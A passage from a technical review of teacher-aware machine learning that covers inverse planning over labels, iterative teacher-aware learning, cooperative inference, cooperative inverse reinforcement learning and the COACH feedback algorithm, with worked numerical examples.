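The pair also did considerably better in the setting where truthful teachers say yes more often and planning helps a literal learner less. This suggests much of the gain came from interpreting the labels well, not only from steering the search.

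These early results show what a learner can gain when its model of the teacher is exactly right. The teacher chose labels with the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, with β = 20 for both. A person will not follow the formula so closely. In the guessing game with ten people, the learner's likelihood allowed for both truthful and planned answers. This learner's lead over a literal learner became statistically significant at the 1% level after 12 of the 15 questions.

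### Learning from the teacher's choice of example

Many machine-learning systems have too many parameters to keep a probability for every possible target, so they use gradient descent instead. They hold a single estimate, measure its error (the loss) on an example, and change each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a learner can take the teacher's intentions into account.

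Their teacher chooses examples instead of labels. In each round a batch of labelled examples, usually 20, comes at random from the data, and the teacher picks the one it considers most helpful. All the labels are true. The teacher cannot see the learner's parameters and may even describe the examples by different features, so the learner first reports its current prediction for every example in the batch. The teacher then scores each example by its *teaching volume*:

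TV(x) = 2η · [learner's loss on x − target's loss on x] − η² · ‖g(x)‖²

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the learner's steps, and g(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on x rises fastest. The first term is large when the learner is wrong about an example that the target gets right. The second term counts against examples that would make the learner jump too far. The teacher picks the example with the highest score.

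A literal learner with the estimate ν takes an ordinary gradient step on the chosen example:

ν̃ = ν − η · g(chosen)

The teacher-aware learner takes this step too. It then considers how likely the teacher would have been to choose that example from the batch if ν̃ were the target, using the softmax rule with teaching volume as the value. Finally, it takes a second step that makes the choice more likely:

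ν_new = ν̃ − 2βη² · [g(chosen) − ḡ]

The gradients in this step are taken at ν̃, and ḡ is their average over the batch, weighted by the probability that the teacher picks each example. The bracket compares the chosen example with those the teacher passed over. When β is zero, the learner assumes the teacher picks at random, and the second step disappears.

For example, suppose a model predicts y as νx, the true ν is 1, and the learner starts at ν = 0. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The batch contains x = 1 with label 1 and x = 2 with label 2. Their teaching volumes are 0.09 and 0.24, so the teacher picks x = 2. A literal learner moves to 0.40. A teacher-aware learner moves to 0.54 if β = 10 and to 0.64 if β = 30, but only to 0.45 if β = 100. At β = 100, the learner was already almost certain that the teacher would pick x = 2, so the choice gives it little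 new information.

### What the theorem guarantees

Yuan and colleagues prove that if both learners start a round with the same estimate, the teacher-aware learner finishes it at least as close to the target as the literal learner. The theorem has four conditions:

- The chosen example also has the highest teaching volume by the learner's own estimate.
- The gradients have an upper limit on their size.
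- Using the chosen example instead of the runner-up would move the learner towards the target.
- β is large enough.

The last condition makes the result weaker than it may seem. In the proof, the second step shrinks toward zero as β grows, while its direction converges to the contrast between the chosen example and the runner-up. A very short step in a good direction cannot overshoot, so it does not set the learner back, but it may help very little. The paper's abstract describes the learner as "provably faster", but the theorem shows only that it is no slower and gives no figure for the speed-up.

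A corollary extends the guarantee to a whole course of teaching, up to a small error. It requires the loss to change smoothly from one example to the next, and every example to have a close neighbour in each batch. Yuan and colleagues note that the second condition is very likely to hold when the batch is large enough, though their experiments used batches of 20. The corollary also requires that when one learner is closer to the target than another, it stays closer after each receives its best example. Earlier work proved this for squared error on data within a fixed range. The whole analysis covers convex losses, which have no local low points above the overall minimum, and models whose output depends on a weighted sum of features.

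### Results with machine teachers

The experiments compared the teacher-aware learner with a literal learner that had the same teacher, and with two learners that had no teacher. One of these used a random example from each batch and the other used the whole batch. The tasks included:

- regression and classification with artificial data
- classifying images from three standard collections, where the teacher taught only the last layer of a neural network
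- learning to judge which of two forms of an equation is simpler
- learning the rewards on an 8 × 8 grid from examples of good moves.

In most tasks, the teacher-aware learner converged within 2,000 rounds, while the literal learner with the same teacher had made only limited progress by then. The literal learner did somewhat better than the learners without a teacher, so most of the improvement came from how the teacher-aware learner interpreted the teacher's choices. The teacher-aware learner still did better than the literal learner when it could compare the chosen example with only one other from the batch.

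The result held when teacher and learner used different features. In one image task, the learner's features came from a network with nine convolutional layers and the teacher's from a network with six or twelve. Yuan and colleagues gradually reduced β during this task because they expected the learner's model of the teacher to become less accurate towards the end.

Some of the teacher-aware learner's advantage in this comparison may come from taking larger steps. All the learners used a learning rate of 0.001, but the teacher-aware learner also took a second step. With β = 60,000, the value for one of the classification tasks, that step multiplies the difference between gradients by 0.12, which is 120 times the learning rate. The difference is small when one example clearly stands out, but a comparison with a literal learner that had a higher learning rate would still have been useful.

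### Results with human teachers

Yuan and colleagues also asked 20 university students to teach a learner which squares on a 5 × 5 map were good, bad or neutral. In each round, ten arrows appeared on randomly chosen squares, each showing a possible move, and the student picked the arrow that would help the learner most. The screen showed the learner's current estimate of the rewards and the moves it was most likely to make. Every student taught both a literal and a teacher-aware learner on five maps, and the order of the two varied.

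The teacher-aware learner estimated the true rewards more accurately, chose moves more like the correct ones, and collected more reward. All three differences were significant at the 1% level. The learner used the same teacher model for people as for the machine teacher. It did worse with people on every map, as one would expect if they do not choose arrows by teaching volume.

In a control condition, a program picked arrows at random, and the teacher-aware learner had no advantage. This is evidence that step size alone does not explain the earlier results, because larger steps helped only when the choice of example contained information.

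The study was an early proof of concept in which people could see the learner's state. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* also assumes that the teacher understands how a literal learner will respond, which a person may not. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) tested a learner that tracks what its human teacher believes about it and gives feedback when those beliefs seem wrong. People gave this learner more informative lessons than they gave simpler learners, and tended to finish successfully sooner. The 2026 study found no support for the prediction that they would also feel more confident as teachers, and no clear differences in how long they deliberated. Many seem to have found an adequate way to teach whichever learner they had.

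### A comparison with demonstrations

Teachers can also communicate a target by demonstrating it. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested all four combinations of teacher and learner with simulated robot arms that could arrange three blocks in 35 ways. A demonstration often fits several goals. For example, if the red and green blocks are already together, moving the blue block to them could mean "put blue next to green" or "put blue next to red".

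The planning teacher received extra reward in training when it could infer its own goal from its movements. This reduced the share of ambiguous demonstrations in a set of difficult cases from 64% to 9%. The learner that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call pragmatic received the same kind of extra reward for its own movements. The scores below multiply the learner's accuracy at inferring the goal by its accuracy at reaching goals.

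| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Planning teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Naive teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Planning teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

As in the 2019 simulations, improving both the teacher and the learner gave the best results, and the advantage was largest when data were scarce. But this is not clear evidence for inverse planning, because with 100 demonstrations the pragmatic learner gained a great deal even with a naive teacher, who had no teaching plan to infer. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that their learner has no model of the teacher's policy. It interprets a demonstration by the probability that it would have made the same movements itself, so it probably gained by making its own behaviour for different goals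 easier to tell apart.

### What the inference costs

The one-step learner of Peltola and colleagues can compute the probabilities of the next query once for each label and use them to score every possible target. It does not need a separate simulation for each target because these probabilities depend on the literal learner's beliefs and not on the true target. In each round it has to fit about three models instead of one: one for the literal learner's beliefs after a yes, one for those after a no, and one for its own beliefs.

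None of these posteriors has an exact formula, so Peltola and colleagues approximate each one with a bell-shaped distribution centred on the most probable weights. With 20 words, the calculation was fast enough for people to play the guessing game on a laptop. Sessions averaged 75 minutes for 42 rounds of 15 questions, or about seven seconds per question, including the player's thinking time.

Longer plans make the inference harder because the best later labels depend on the target, so the learner has to solve a planning problem each time it evaluates a candidate target. Peltola and colleagues reduce this work with a "virtual arm" approximation, which stores the next-query probabilities along every path of labels and rescores the paths for each candidate.

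The gradient learner of Yuan and colleagues does not compute a posterior or simulate the future. Its main extra work is computing a gradient for every example in the batch instead of only the chosen one, which ordinary training on small batches already does. Beyond what such training uses, it needs to know only which example the teacher picked. Their longest experiment, with 200 classes of images, ran eight methods for 2,000 rounds each, with 20 repetitions. It took about 12 hours on a 16-core computer, or roughly 0.14 seconds per round. The drawback is that the learner gets a single estimate of the target and no measure of its uncertainty.

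More realistic models of people can take far more computation to invert. *Differentiable User Models* (Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski, 2022) gives the example of a model that simulates how a person's eyes move while searching a computer menu. The model has no formula for the likelihood, so the learner has to run many simulations and compare them with what the person did. Earlier researchers allowed 700 hours of processor time for a single inference with this model and thought their methods had probably still not converged.

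Hämäläinen and colleagues move most of this work to a training phase before anyone uses the system. They train a neural network on about 1,000 simulated users to predict a new user's next action from a few earlier ones. In a test with simulated users, an assistant with this network needed about 8 milliseconds of modelling time per action and cut search time by 45.7%, almost as much as an assistant that already knew the target (46.0%). They name the teacher model of Peltola and colleagues as a candidate for the method but did not test it. A drawback for inferring θ is that the network summarises each user in an internal code and does not directly give a probability for each possible target.

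## What the learner must assume about the teacher's mind

A teacher-aware learner treats the target as the only thing it does not know about the teacher. Its likelihood function fixes everything else, including what the teacher wants, how far ahead the teacher plans and what the teacher thinks the learner believes.

### Six assumptions

In Peltola and colleagues' method, the learner must assume six such answers. The twenty-word example shows what happens when one of them is wrong. Unless stated otherwise, the learner below has just heard "yes" to "theatre" and expects a one-step planning teacher with β = 100.

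- The teacher knows the target. Labels can only reveal what the teacher believes. If a player misreads "cello" as "actor", a good model of the player's planning takes the learner to "actor" sooner. Peltola and colleagues note that people who help a system search for the best design may not know exactly what they are looking for.
- The teacher wants the learner to find the target. A hostile teacher would choose the label with the lowest value, and its yes would mean that the target is almost certainly an animal or a mineral. The learner would give the five arts words 96%.
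- The teacher knows what the learner believes and how it picks queries. Suppose a player with "cello" in mind forgets the first yes and says yes to "theatre" again. The learner takes the second yes as deliberate, so "actor" rises to 97% and "cello" falls below 0.1%.
- The teacher looks a known number of steps ahead. Suppose one label leads to questions worth 0.1 and then 0.5, and the other to questions worth 0.2 and then 0.2. With β = 20, a two-step teacher picks the first label 98% of the time, but a learner that expects a one-step teacher gives that choice a probability of only 12%.
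- The teacher has a known β. If the true value is 20, a yes justifies a probability of 48% for the five arts words, half of what this learner gives them.
- The teacher reasons to a known depth. A truthful teacher with "cello" in mind usually says no to "theatre". The learner would then put "cello" below 0.01%, where a literal learner would put it at 4.4%.

The third assumption covers the learner's query rule as well as its beliefs. If the teacher thinks the learner always asks about its most probable word, neither answer seems likely to bring up "cello" next, so the teacher picks one at random. After a yes, the learner should then raise "actor" to 33% and "cello" to 17%. A learner that expects the teacher to know it uses Thompson sampling gives each word 19%.

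The designer of a system can look up its query rule, but its users have to guess it. Peltola and colleagues therefore count predictability as a statistical advantage as well as a convenience. If users can tell what a system will do next, their answers fit its model of them better. How well people can make these predictions has to be tested in experiments on human teachers.

### Five levels of reasoning

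The learner must also assume how deeply the teacher reasons about the learner, because each can reason about the other's reasoning with no obvious stopping point. *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) distinguishes five levels, which the table illustrates with word-game examples.

| Level | Party | Reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
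| 1 | Teacher | Answers according to the target, whatever the learner believes | Says no to "theatre" because the target is "cello" |
| 2 | Learner | Takes answers literally and asks the question whose answer should be most useful | Asks about "theatre" to find out whether the target is an arts word |
| 3 | Teacher | Infers the learner's beliefs from its questions and answers so as to change them | Says yes to "theatre" to keep the learner away from animals |
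| 4 | Learner | Interprets answers as steering, and may use a question to reveal its own beliefs | Asks about "zinc" partly to show that it suspects a mineral |
| 5 | Teacher | Considers why the learner asked the question | Decides whether "zinc" was a real question or a hint |

The level 3 teacher is a planning teacher, but it does not start out knowing what the learner believes. It treats each query x as evidence about the learner's belief b:

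p(b | x) ∝ p(x | b) · p(b)

It then prefers the label that should leave the learner with the most confidence in the true target:

p(y | x, θ) ∝ exp(β · E[p(θ | x, y, b)])

E averages over the beliefs the learner may hold. Peltola and colleagues' teacher instead knows the learner's beliefs from the history and scores the learner's next query. The two goals coincide in the twenty-word example because a learner that uses Thompson sampling asks about "cello" with exactly the probability it assigns to "cello".

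At level 4, the learner's questions can also inform the teacher. The learner may choose a question that makes its own beliefs easy to identify, so that the teacher can see what needs correcting. Peltola and colleagues' teacher-aware learner only partly reaches this level. It interprets answers as coming from a teacher who plans, but it chooses questions without considering what the teacher could learn from them.

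A level 5 teacher judges whether a question is a plain request for information or a rhetorical question. It divides the probability that a level 2 learner, who wants information, would ask the question by the probability that a level 4 learner, who wants to make a point, would ask it, averaging each over the beliefs the learner may hold. A ratio above 1 favours a request for information, and a ratio below 1 favours a rhetorical question. For example, "Is this not how it is?" has an obvious answer, so a learner seeking information would rarely ask it. If such a learner asks it 1% of the time and a learner with a point to make asks it 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.05, and the teacher should take the question as a hint. Keurulainen and colleagues add that a level 6 learner could ask something obvious on purpose, to make sure the teacher recognises the hint.

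### Reading a false belief from the questions

Keurulainen and colleagues also simulated a level 3 teacher. The learner is a car-shopping website that estimates a buyer's preferred price by showing two prices at a time and asking which suits the buyer better. Its model divides buyers into two groups, one looking for cheap used cars and the other for luxury cars, centred on −3 and +3 on a standardised price scale. It gives the cheap group a probability of 90%. This buyer's preferred price is 2, so the website will probably start with prices that are too low.

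The website chooses pairs by *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce its uncertainty on average. A website that suspects a cheap-car buyer learns most from comparisons between cheap cars, so its questions give its suspicion away. The simulated buyer sees five pairs and looks for the belief under which those five questions would have been most informative:

b̂ = the belief b that maximises Σ I(θ; y | pairᵢ, b)

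Here I is the expected information gain of a pair for a website with belief b. The belief the buyer inferred predicted much the same pattern of informative questions as the website's true belief. In a harder test, the two groups had probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the buyer saw 20 pairs. The buyer could locate both groups and tell that the website was unsure which group it was dealing with, but it did not always infer the exact belief.

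The buyer then chose a teaching example: two prices and which of them it preferred. A buyer who ignored the five questions and assumed that the website had no prior belief picked two prices close to its true preference. A buyer who had inferred the website's false belief picked one price from the middle of the cheap group and one close to its true preference. That comparison shows the website directly that the expensive car is better than the one it had in mind.

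This early simulation involved no people, and the buyer correctly assumed that the website was maximising information gain. Keurulainen and colleagues describe the second example as likely to teach faster, but they did not measure how much faster. The buyer also had more freedom than a teacher who controls only labels, because it composed the whole comparison and did not have to wait for a query from the website. In the later experiment with human teachers, *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), the learner corrected the teacher's false beliefs.

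### Why nesting becomes expensive

Multi-agent researchers have a general framework for this kind of reasoning, the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process* (interactive POMDP). In an ordinary POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and acts on probabilities for the part it cannot see. An interactive POMDP adds the other agents to the unknown part, so the decision-maker also keeps probabilities for how they think. A level 0 agent treats everyone else as part of the environment. A level 1 agent models the others as level 0 agents, a level 2 agent models them as level 1 agents, and so on.

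Peltola and colleagues place their teacher at level 0 because it treats the learner as an environment that responds to labels. They place their teacher-aware learner at level 1. Keurulainen and colleagues start counting from the truthful teacher, so the same pair would be at levels 3 and 4 in their scheme.

Interactive POMDPs take a lot of computation to solve for three reasons. The agent needs probabilities for every combination of world state and possible mind of the other agent, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and each level requires solutions to the levels below it. Peltola and colleagues call the last of these the "curse of nestedness". Suppose an agent at each level considers ten possible models of the other. A level 1 agent must solve ten simpler problems before it can choose an action. A level 2 agent must solve ten level 1 problems, each with ten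 problems inside it, and a level 3 agent has a thousand at the bottom. Peltola and colleagues reported in 2019 that approximate methods worked poorly even on medium-sized problems and that researchers had mostly tested them on toy ones.

The teacher-aware learner avoids most of this computation by stopping at level 1 and modeling nothing outside the conversation. The history of queries and labels also determines the literal learner's beliefs, so the teacher-aware learner doesn't need to consider many versions of what the teacher might think the learner believes. This simplification assumes that the teacher has kept track of the history.

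### Grass and pavement

A small example shows the effect of depth exactly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may use the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. The robot watches a person walk to a goal. If grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, and a literal teacher takes each half the time.

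The theory of *cooperative inference* describes how the teacher's choices and the learner's conclusions can adapt to each other. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, define it by two equations, where d is what the teacher shows:

P_L(θ | d) ∝ P_T(d | θ) · P(θ)

P_T(d | θ) ∝ P_L(θ | d) · P(d)

In the first equation, the learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's current probability of showing each demonstration as the likelihood. In the second, the teacher shows a demonstration d more often the more strongly it would lead the learner to the target. P(d) accounts for some demonstrations being more natural than others. One starts with the literal teacher, solves the first equation, substitutes the result into the second, and repeats.

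Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in the two rules. It expects to see pavement with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and ½ if grass is allowed, so seeing pavement raises its belief that grass is forbidden to 2/3. A planning teacher who knows that grass is allowed can work out that this robot's belief in the correct rule would be 1/3 after pavement and 1 after grass. If the teacher chooses in proportion to these numbers, it takes the pavement a quarter of the time. A robot that expects this teacher compares 1 with ¼ when it sees pavement, so its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 4/5.

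| Depth | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Belief that grass is forbidden, after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Literal teacher and learner | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One level deeper | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| Two levels deeper | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| n levels deeper | 1/(2n + 2) | (2n + 2)/(2n + 3) |

The robot's belief grows because the teacher has more and more reason to use the grass when it can, so walking on the pavement becomes evidence that the teacher had no choice. The gains shrink quickly, and the belief reaches 99% only after 49 levels beyond the literal pair.

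Yang and colleagues measure communication by the probability that a learner who samples a conclusion from its posterior picks the teacher's target, averaged over the targets. In this example that probability is also 2/3, then 4/5, then 6/7, so deeper reasoning helps whichever rule is true, provided teacher and learner reason to matching depths. How much a mismatch hurts communication depends on which of them reasons more deeply.

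Continuing forever leads to perfect communication only in some problems. Yang and colleagues prove which ones, assuming there are as many demonstrations as targets and the prior probabilities are equal. The starting probabilities form a table with a row for each demonstration and a column for each target. Communication becomes perfect exactly when the rows and columns can be reordered so that the main diagonal has no zeros and every entry on one side of it is zero. The grass table meets this condition because the teacher never walks on forbidden grass.

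If the literal teacher strays onto forbidden grass 10% of the time, the table has no zeros, and the robot's belief after seeing pavement stops at 75% however deeply both sides reason. Even a 1% chance of straying limits it to 91%. The result in this example therefore depends largely on common knowledge that some demonstrations are impossible for some targets, and noisy human behaviour rarely provides such certainty.

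The speed of the process also depends on how firmly the teacher prefers the better demonstration. If it chooses in proportion to the squares of the robot's beliefs, the weights for pavement and grass are 1/9 and 1. The robot then reaches 10/11 after one level, as much as four levels achieve with the original rule. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, the planning teacher always walks on the grass when it is allowed, so the robot can conclude from one walk on the pavement that grass is not allowed. Since a strong reaction to pavement could come from a deep learner or from a shallow one that expects a very reliable teacher, we cannot separately check the learner's assumptions about depth and β from one such inference.

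### When the teacher's actions also do the work

In the word game, a label matters only for its effect on the learner, but a person working alongside a robot has to get the job done as well as show what the job is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both can act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Both gain when the human teaches the robot the goal, because the robot is more useful once it knows it.

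Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as an expert would with no robot watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects it. In their two-turn example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

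Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 on the first turn and gains 4.1 on the second.

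The same calculation gives the best choice for every θ. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, two paperclips to 92θ, and two staples to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore best for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas an expert would choose it only at exactly 0.5. If the robot anticipates this, it takes one of each to mean that θ lies in that range. The average θ in that range is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither side has a reason to change again.

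Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid in which the human first steered the robot and the robot then acted alone. In an expert demonstration, the human steered straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In an instructive demonstration, the human visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot inferred the reward more accurately and behaved better after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones.

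The robot learned best when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects the human to act randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, it predicts the same route for many different reward functions, so the human has no way to show it which one is right. This early result came from simulated humans who knew how the robot learned, so it shows what teaching could achieve more than how people would teach.

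### An equilibrium between teaching and interpretation

In the paperclip example, one revision was enough to make the two strategies fit each other. In longer tasks, the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the correct interpretation depends on how the human chooses. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a pair of strategies in which both are right about each other. The human follows the softmax rule,

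p(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a; θ))

where a is the action, s is the situation and b is the robot's current belief. (The full rule also includes the robot's own action, which the human sees first.) The robot uses this as its likelihood. But Q, the value of the action, includes everything that the robot will do later, which depends on the belief it forms after seeing a. Fisac and colleagues start from the end of the task and work backwards, and at each step they find values and interpretations that are consistent with each other. This replaces the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs with a single equation for each step.

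One test of the result used a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to work out which of four recipes a human was preparing. With the human's rationality set at β = 5, the pair finished the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human acted as an expert and the robot assumed this. With a perfectly rational human, the figures were 100% and 71%. At β = 1, they were 29% and 24%, because the human's nearly random choices did little to advance the recipe or show the robot which one it was.

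The robot's interpretation alone can determine whether it infers the right recipe. In a simpler version with two recipes, the human wants soup but the robot expects salad. Under either approach, the human waits for a turn instead of chopping spinach. A robot that expects an expert fails to infer the recipe from this, while one that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps with the soup.

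Finding such solutions used to be practical only for tiny games. The standard method plans for the human and robot together and has to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With three actions and six recipes, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes the need to consider them all. The human knows the goal, and the planner has the robot's planned response to each human action, so it can compute the human's best action for each goal directly. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for humans who make mistakes, if their choices depend on the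 values of their actions in a known way.

These larger solutions contain actions that make sense only as messages. In one game, a sandwich needs meat and two slices of bread, and soup needs meat, one slice of bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A human who wants soup adds a tomato, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that the human wants a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have added a tomato. In simulations with four recipes, human-robot pairs prepared the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught this way, averaged over different assumptions in the robot's training.

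More recent work suggests that some problems need little depth. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) starts with a human who ignores the robot's learning. It then adds a robot that learns from this human's behaviour, a human who takes that robot's learning into account, and a robot that interprets the second human correctly. The paper reports that, for the class of problems it considers, this last robot already reaches an optimal equilibrium. The paperclip example behaves the same way, but the grass example with proportional choice keeps improving indefinitely as levels are added. The depth a learner needs therefore depends on the problem and on how decisively the teacher chooses.

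### What brings both sides to the same equilibrium

Several pairs of teacher and learner strategies can fit together perfectly. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. "Blue means blue" works, but so does "blue means red", as long as both sides follow it. The kitchen example has the same ambiguity. If a human who wants soup always begins with a tomato, adding bread would identify a sandwich just as clearly as waiting does. If the robot and the human each computed a different pair of strategies, both could act sensibly and still misunderstand each other.

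The mathematics of the game does not determine which of these conventions a teacher and learner will use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of strategies as the pair that would work best if the human and robot could coordinate perfectly before the human learned the goal. They acknowledge that designers cannot program a human to follow such a strategy and leave the problem open, though they suggest that these solutions might help to train people as teachers. Fisac and colleagues point to *focal points*, solutions that people converge on without discussion because they stand out, as matching colours do. They expect that robots will need some account of what stands out to people, but their method does not include one.

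The teacher and learner can also settle on a convention by starting from a literal learner. Suppose both know that the blue button, taken literally, means the blue object 60% of the time. A teacher who always picks the better signal will press the blue button for the blue object, and a learner who expects this can be certain which object is meant. Peltola and colleagues' learner has this kind of starting point, because the teacher plans for a learner who takes yes and no at face value. The method works only if the teacher and learner assume the same literal meanings.

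No two people, and no person and machine, start with exactly the same beliefs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, ask whether small differences matter. They treat communication as *optimal transport*, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. The parties share a prior over targets, a prior over demonstrations, and a table of how well each demonstration fits each target. Alternately rescaling the table's rows and columns, as in the grass example, gives the best plan for both parties.

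Wang and colleagues prove that this plan changes continuously with the priors and the table, so if one party's priors and table approach the other's, its plan does too, provided that both plans exist. When every entry in the table is positive, the plan is also smooth, so one can calculate how it responds to a small change and correct it without starting again. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) had already proved a form of stability for parties whose beliefs differ, in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*.

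Continuity guarantees that a small enough difference does little harm, but the difference may have to be very small. In the grass example, suppose one side thinks a literal teacher never walks on forbidden grass and the other thinks it happens 1% of the time. If both reason without limit, then after seeing pavement the first should be certain and the second should be 91% confident. To narrow that gap to one percentage point, they would have to agree on the probability of walking on forbidden grass to within about 1 in 10,000. The smoothness result does not apply here because the table contains a zero.

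Wang and colleagues argue that models stopping after one or two rounds are often much more sensitive to errors about the other party than models that continue to the end. The grass example shows the opposite pattern. The same 1% disagreement changes the literal learner's belief by only 0.2 percentage points, and the gap widens with each level.

The result also assumes that the teacher's decisiveness is fixed and finite. Suppose the human thinks the blue button literally means blue 51% of the time, while the robot thinks 49%. If both assume the human always chooses the better signal, the human presses blue for blue, the robot brings red, and they fail on every attempt. If they choose and interpret in proportion to these probabilities, they succeed about half the time, almost exactly as often as they would with identical beliefs. The disagreement does little harm under this proportional rule,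 but only because the rule makes so little use of the signal.

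## Feedback that depends on what the learner currently does

A learner can make sense of some inconsistent labels without simulating the teacher's plan. For example, a dog owner might praise a puppy for stopping at the kerb and, a month later, scold it for stopping there without sitting. The owner's goal is the same, but the dog has improved, and the owner judges each action against what the dog usually does.

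### Praise as a comparison

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, propose that praise and blame follow the *advantage function*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. V(s) is the average value of the learner's actions there, weighted by how often it takes each one. The advantage is positive if the action is better than the learner's average and negative if it is worse.

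Suppose there are three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. A beginner picks the first action 90% of the time and the second 10%, so its average is 0.5. A more advanced learner picks the third action 90% of the time and the second 10%, so its average is 9.5.

| Action | Value | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage for the advanced learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.5 | −9.5 |
| Second | 5 | +4.5 | −4.5 |
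| Third | 10 | +9.5 | +0.5 |

The teacher should praise the beginner for the second action and blame the advanced learner for it. A learner that expects each action to always be judged the same way would see this as a contradiction.

Animal trainers learn to use three patterns of feedback, and MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage function produces all of them:

- *Differential feedback* is stronger for larger changes. The beginner gets about twice as much praise for the third action as for the second.
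- *Diminishing returns* means that praise for a good action fades as the learner adopts it. Praise for the third action falls from 9.5 to 0.5, and reaches zero when the learner always picks it.
- *Policy shaping* means praising an imperfect action while it is an improvement and blaming the learner for it later. In the example, the second action goes from praise to blame when the learner's average passes 5.

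Diminishing returns save the teacher work, since the teacher can stop giving feedback on what the learner already does well. Policy shaping is useful when the learner is unlikely to find the best action by chance, because the teacher can reward steps towards it.

### The COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In a standard actor-critic system, one part of the program acts and another estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. In COACH, a person's feedback replaces the second part. After each action, the learner changes its parameters w, the numbers that determine its policy π, by

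Δw = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in w that makes the action more likely. Praise moves w in this direction, and blame moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions getting more updates than rare ones.

Suppose the learner in the example chooses actions by the softmax rule and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the beginner tries the second action and receives +4.5, its probability of choosing that action rises from 10% to 20%. If the advanced learner tries it and receives −4.5, the probability falls from 10% to about 5%.

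The teacher does not need to know V(s) exactly. The teacher can subtract a different baseline from Q, and the update will still point towards higher total reward on average, as long as the baseline is the same for every action in that situation. Comparing today's action with last week's behaviour therefore doesn't change the average direction of the update. MacGlashan and colleagues show that with such feedback COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

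COACH needs only one gradient calculation per label, whereas inverse planning must simulate a literal learner and score possible targets. But COACH learns only how to act and, like the gradient learner of Yuan and colleagues, has no measure of its uncertainty.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep reinforcement learning and kept its assumption that human feedback is an unbiased estimate of the advantage.

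### Whether people give feedback this way

Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as training goes on. This fits the advantage function, but people might also get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether people would praise or blame the same action depending on what the learner had done before.

Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

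Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, one group saw the dog cross the green squares, another saw it take a detour that avoided them, and the last group saw it take the best route. In the third walk, every dog took that same detour. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third walk.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Change in the third walk | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
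|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed green squares | Better | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

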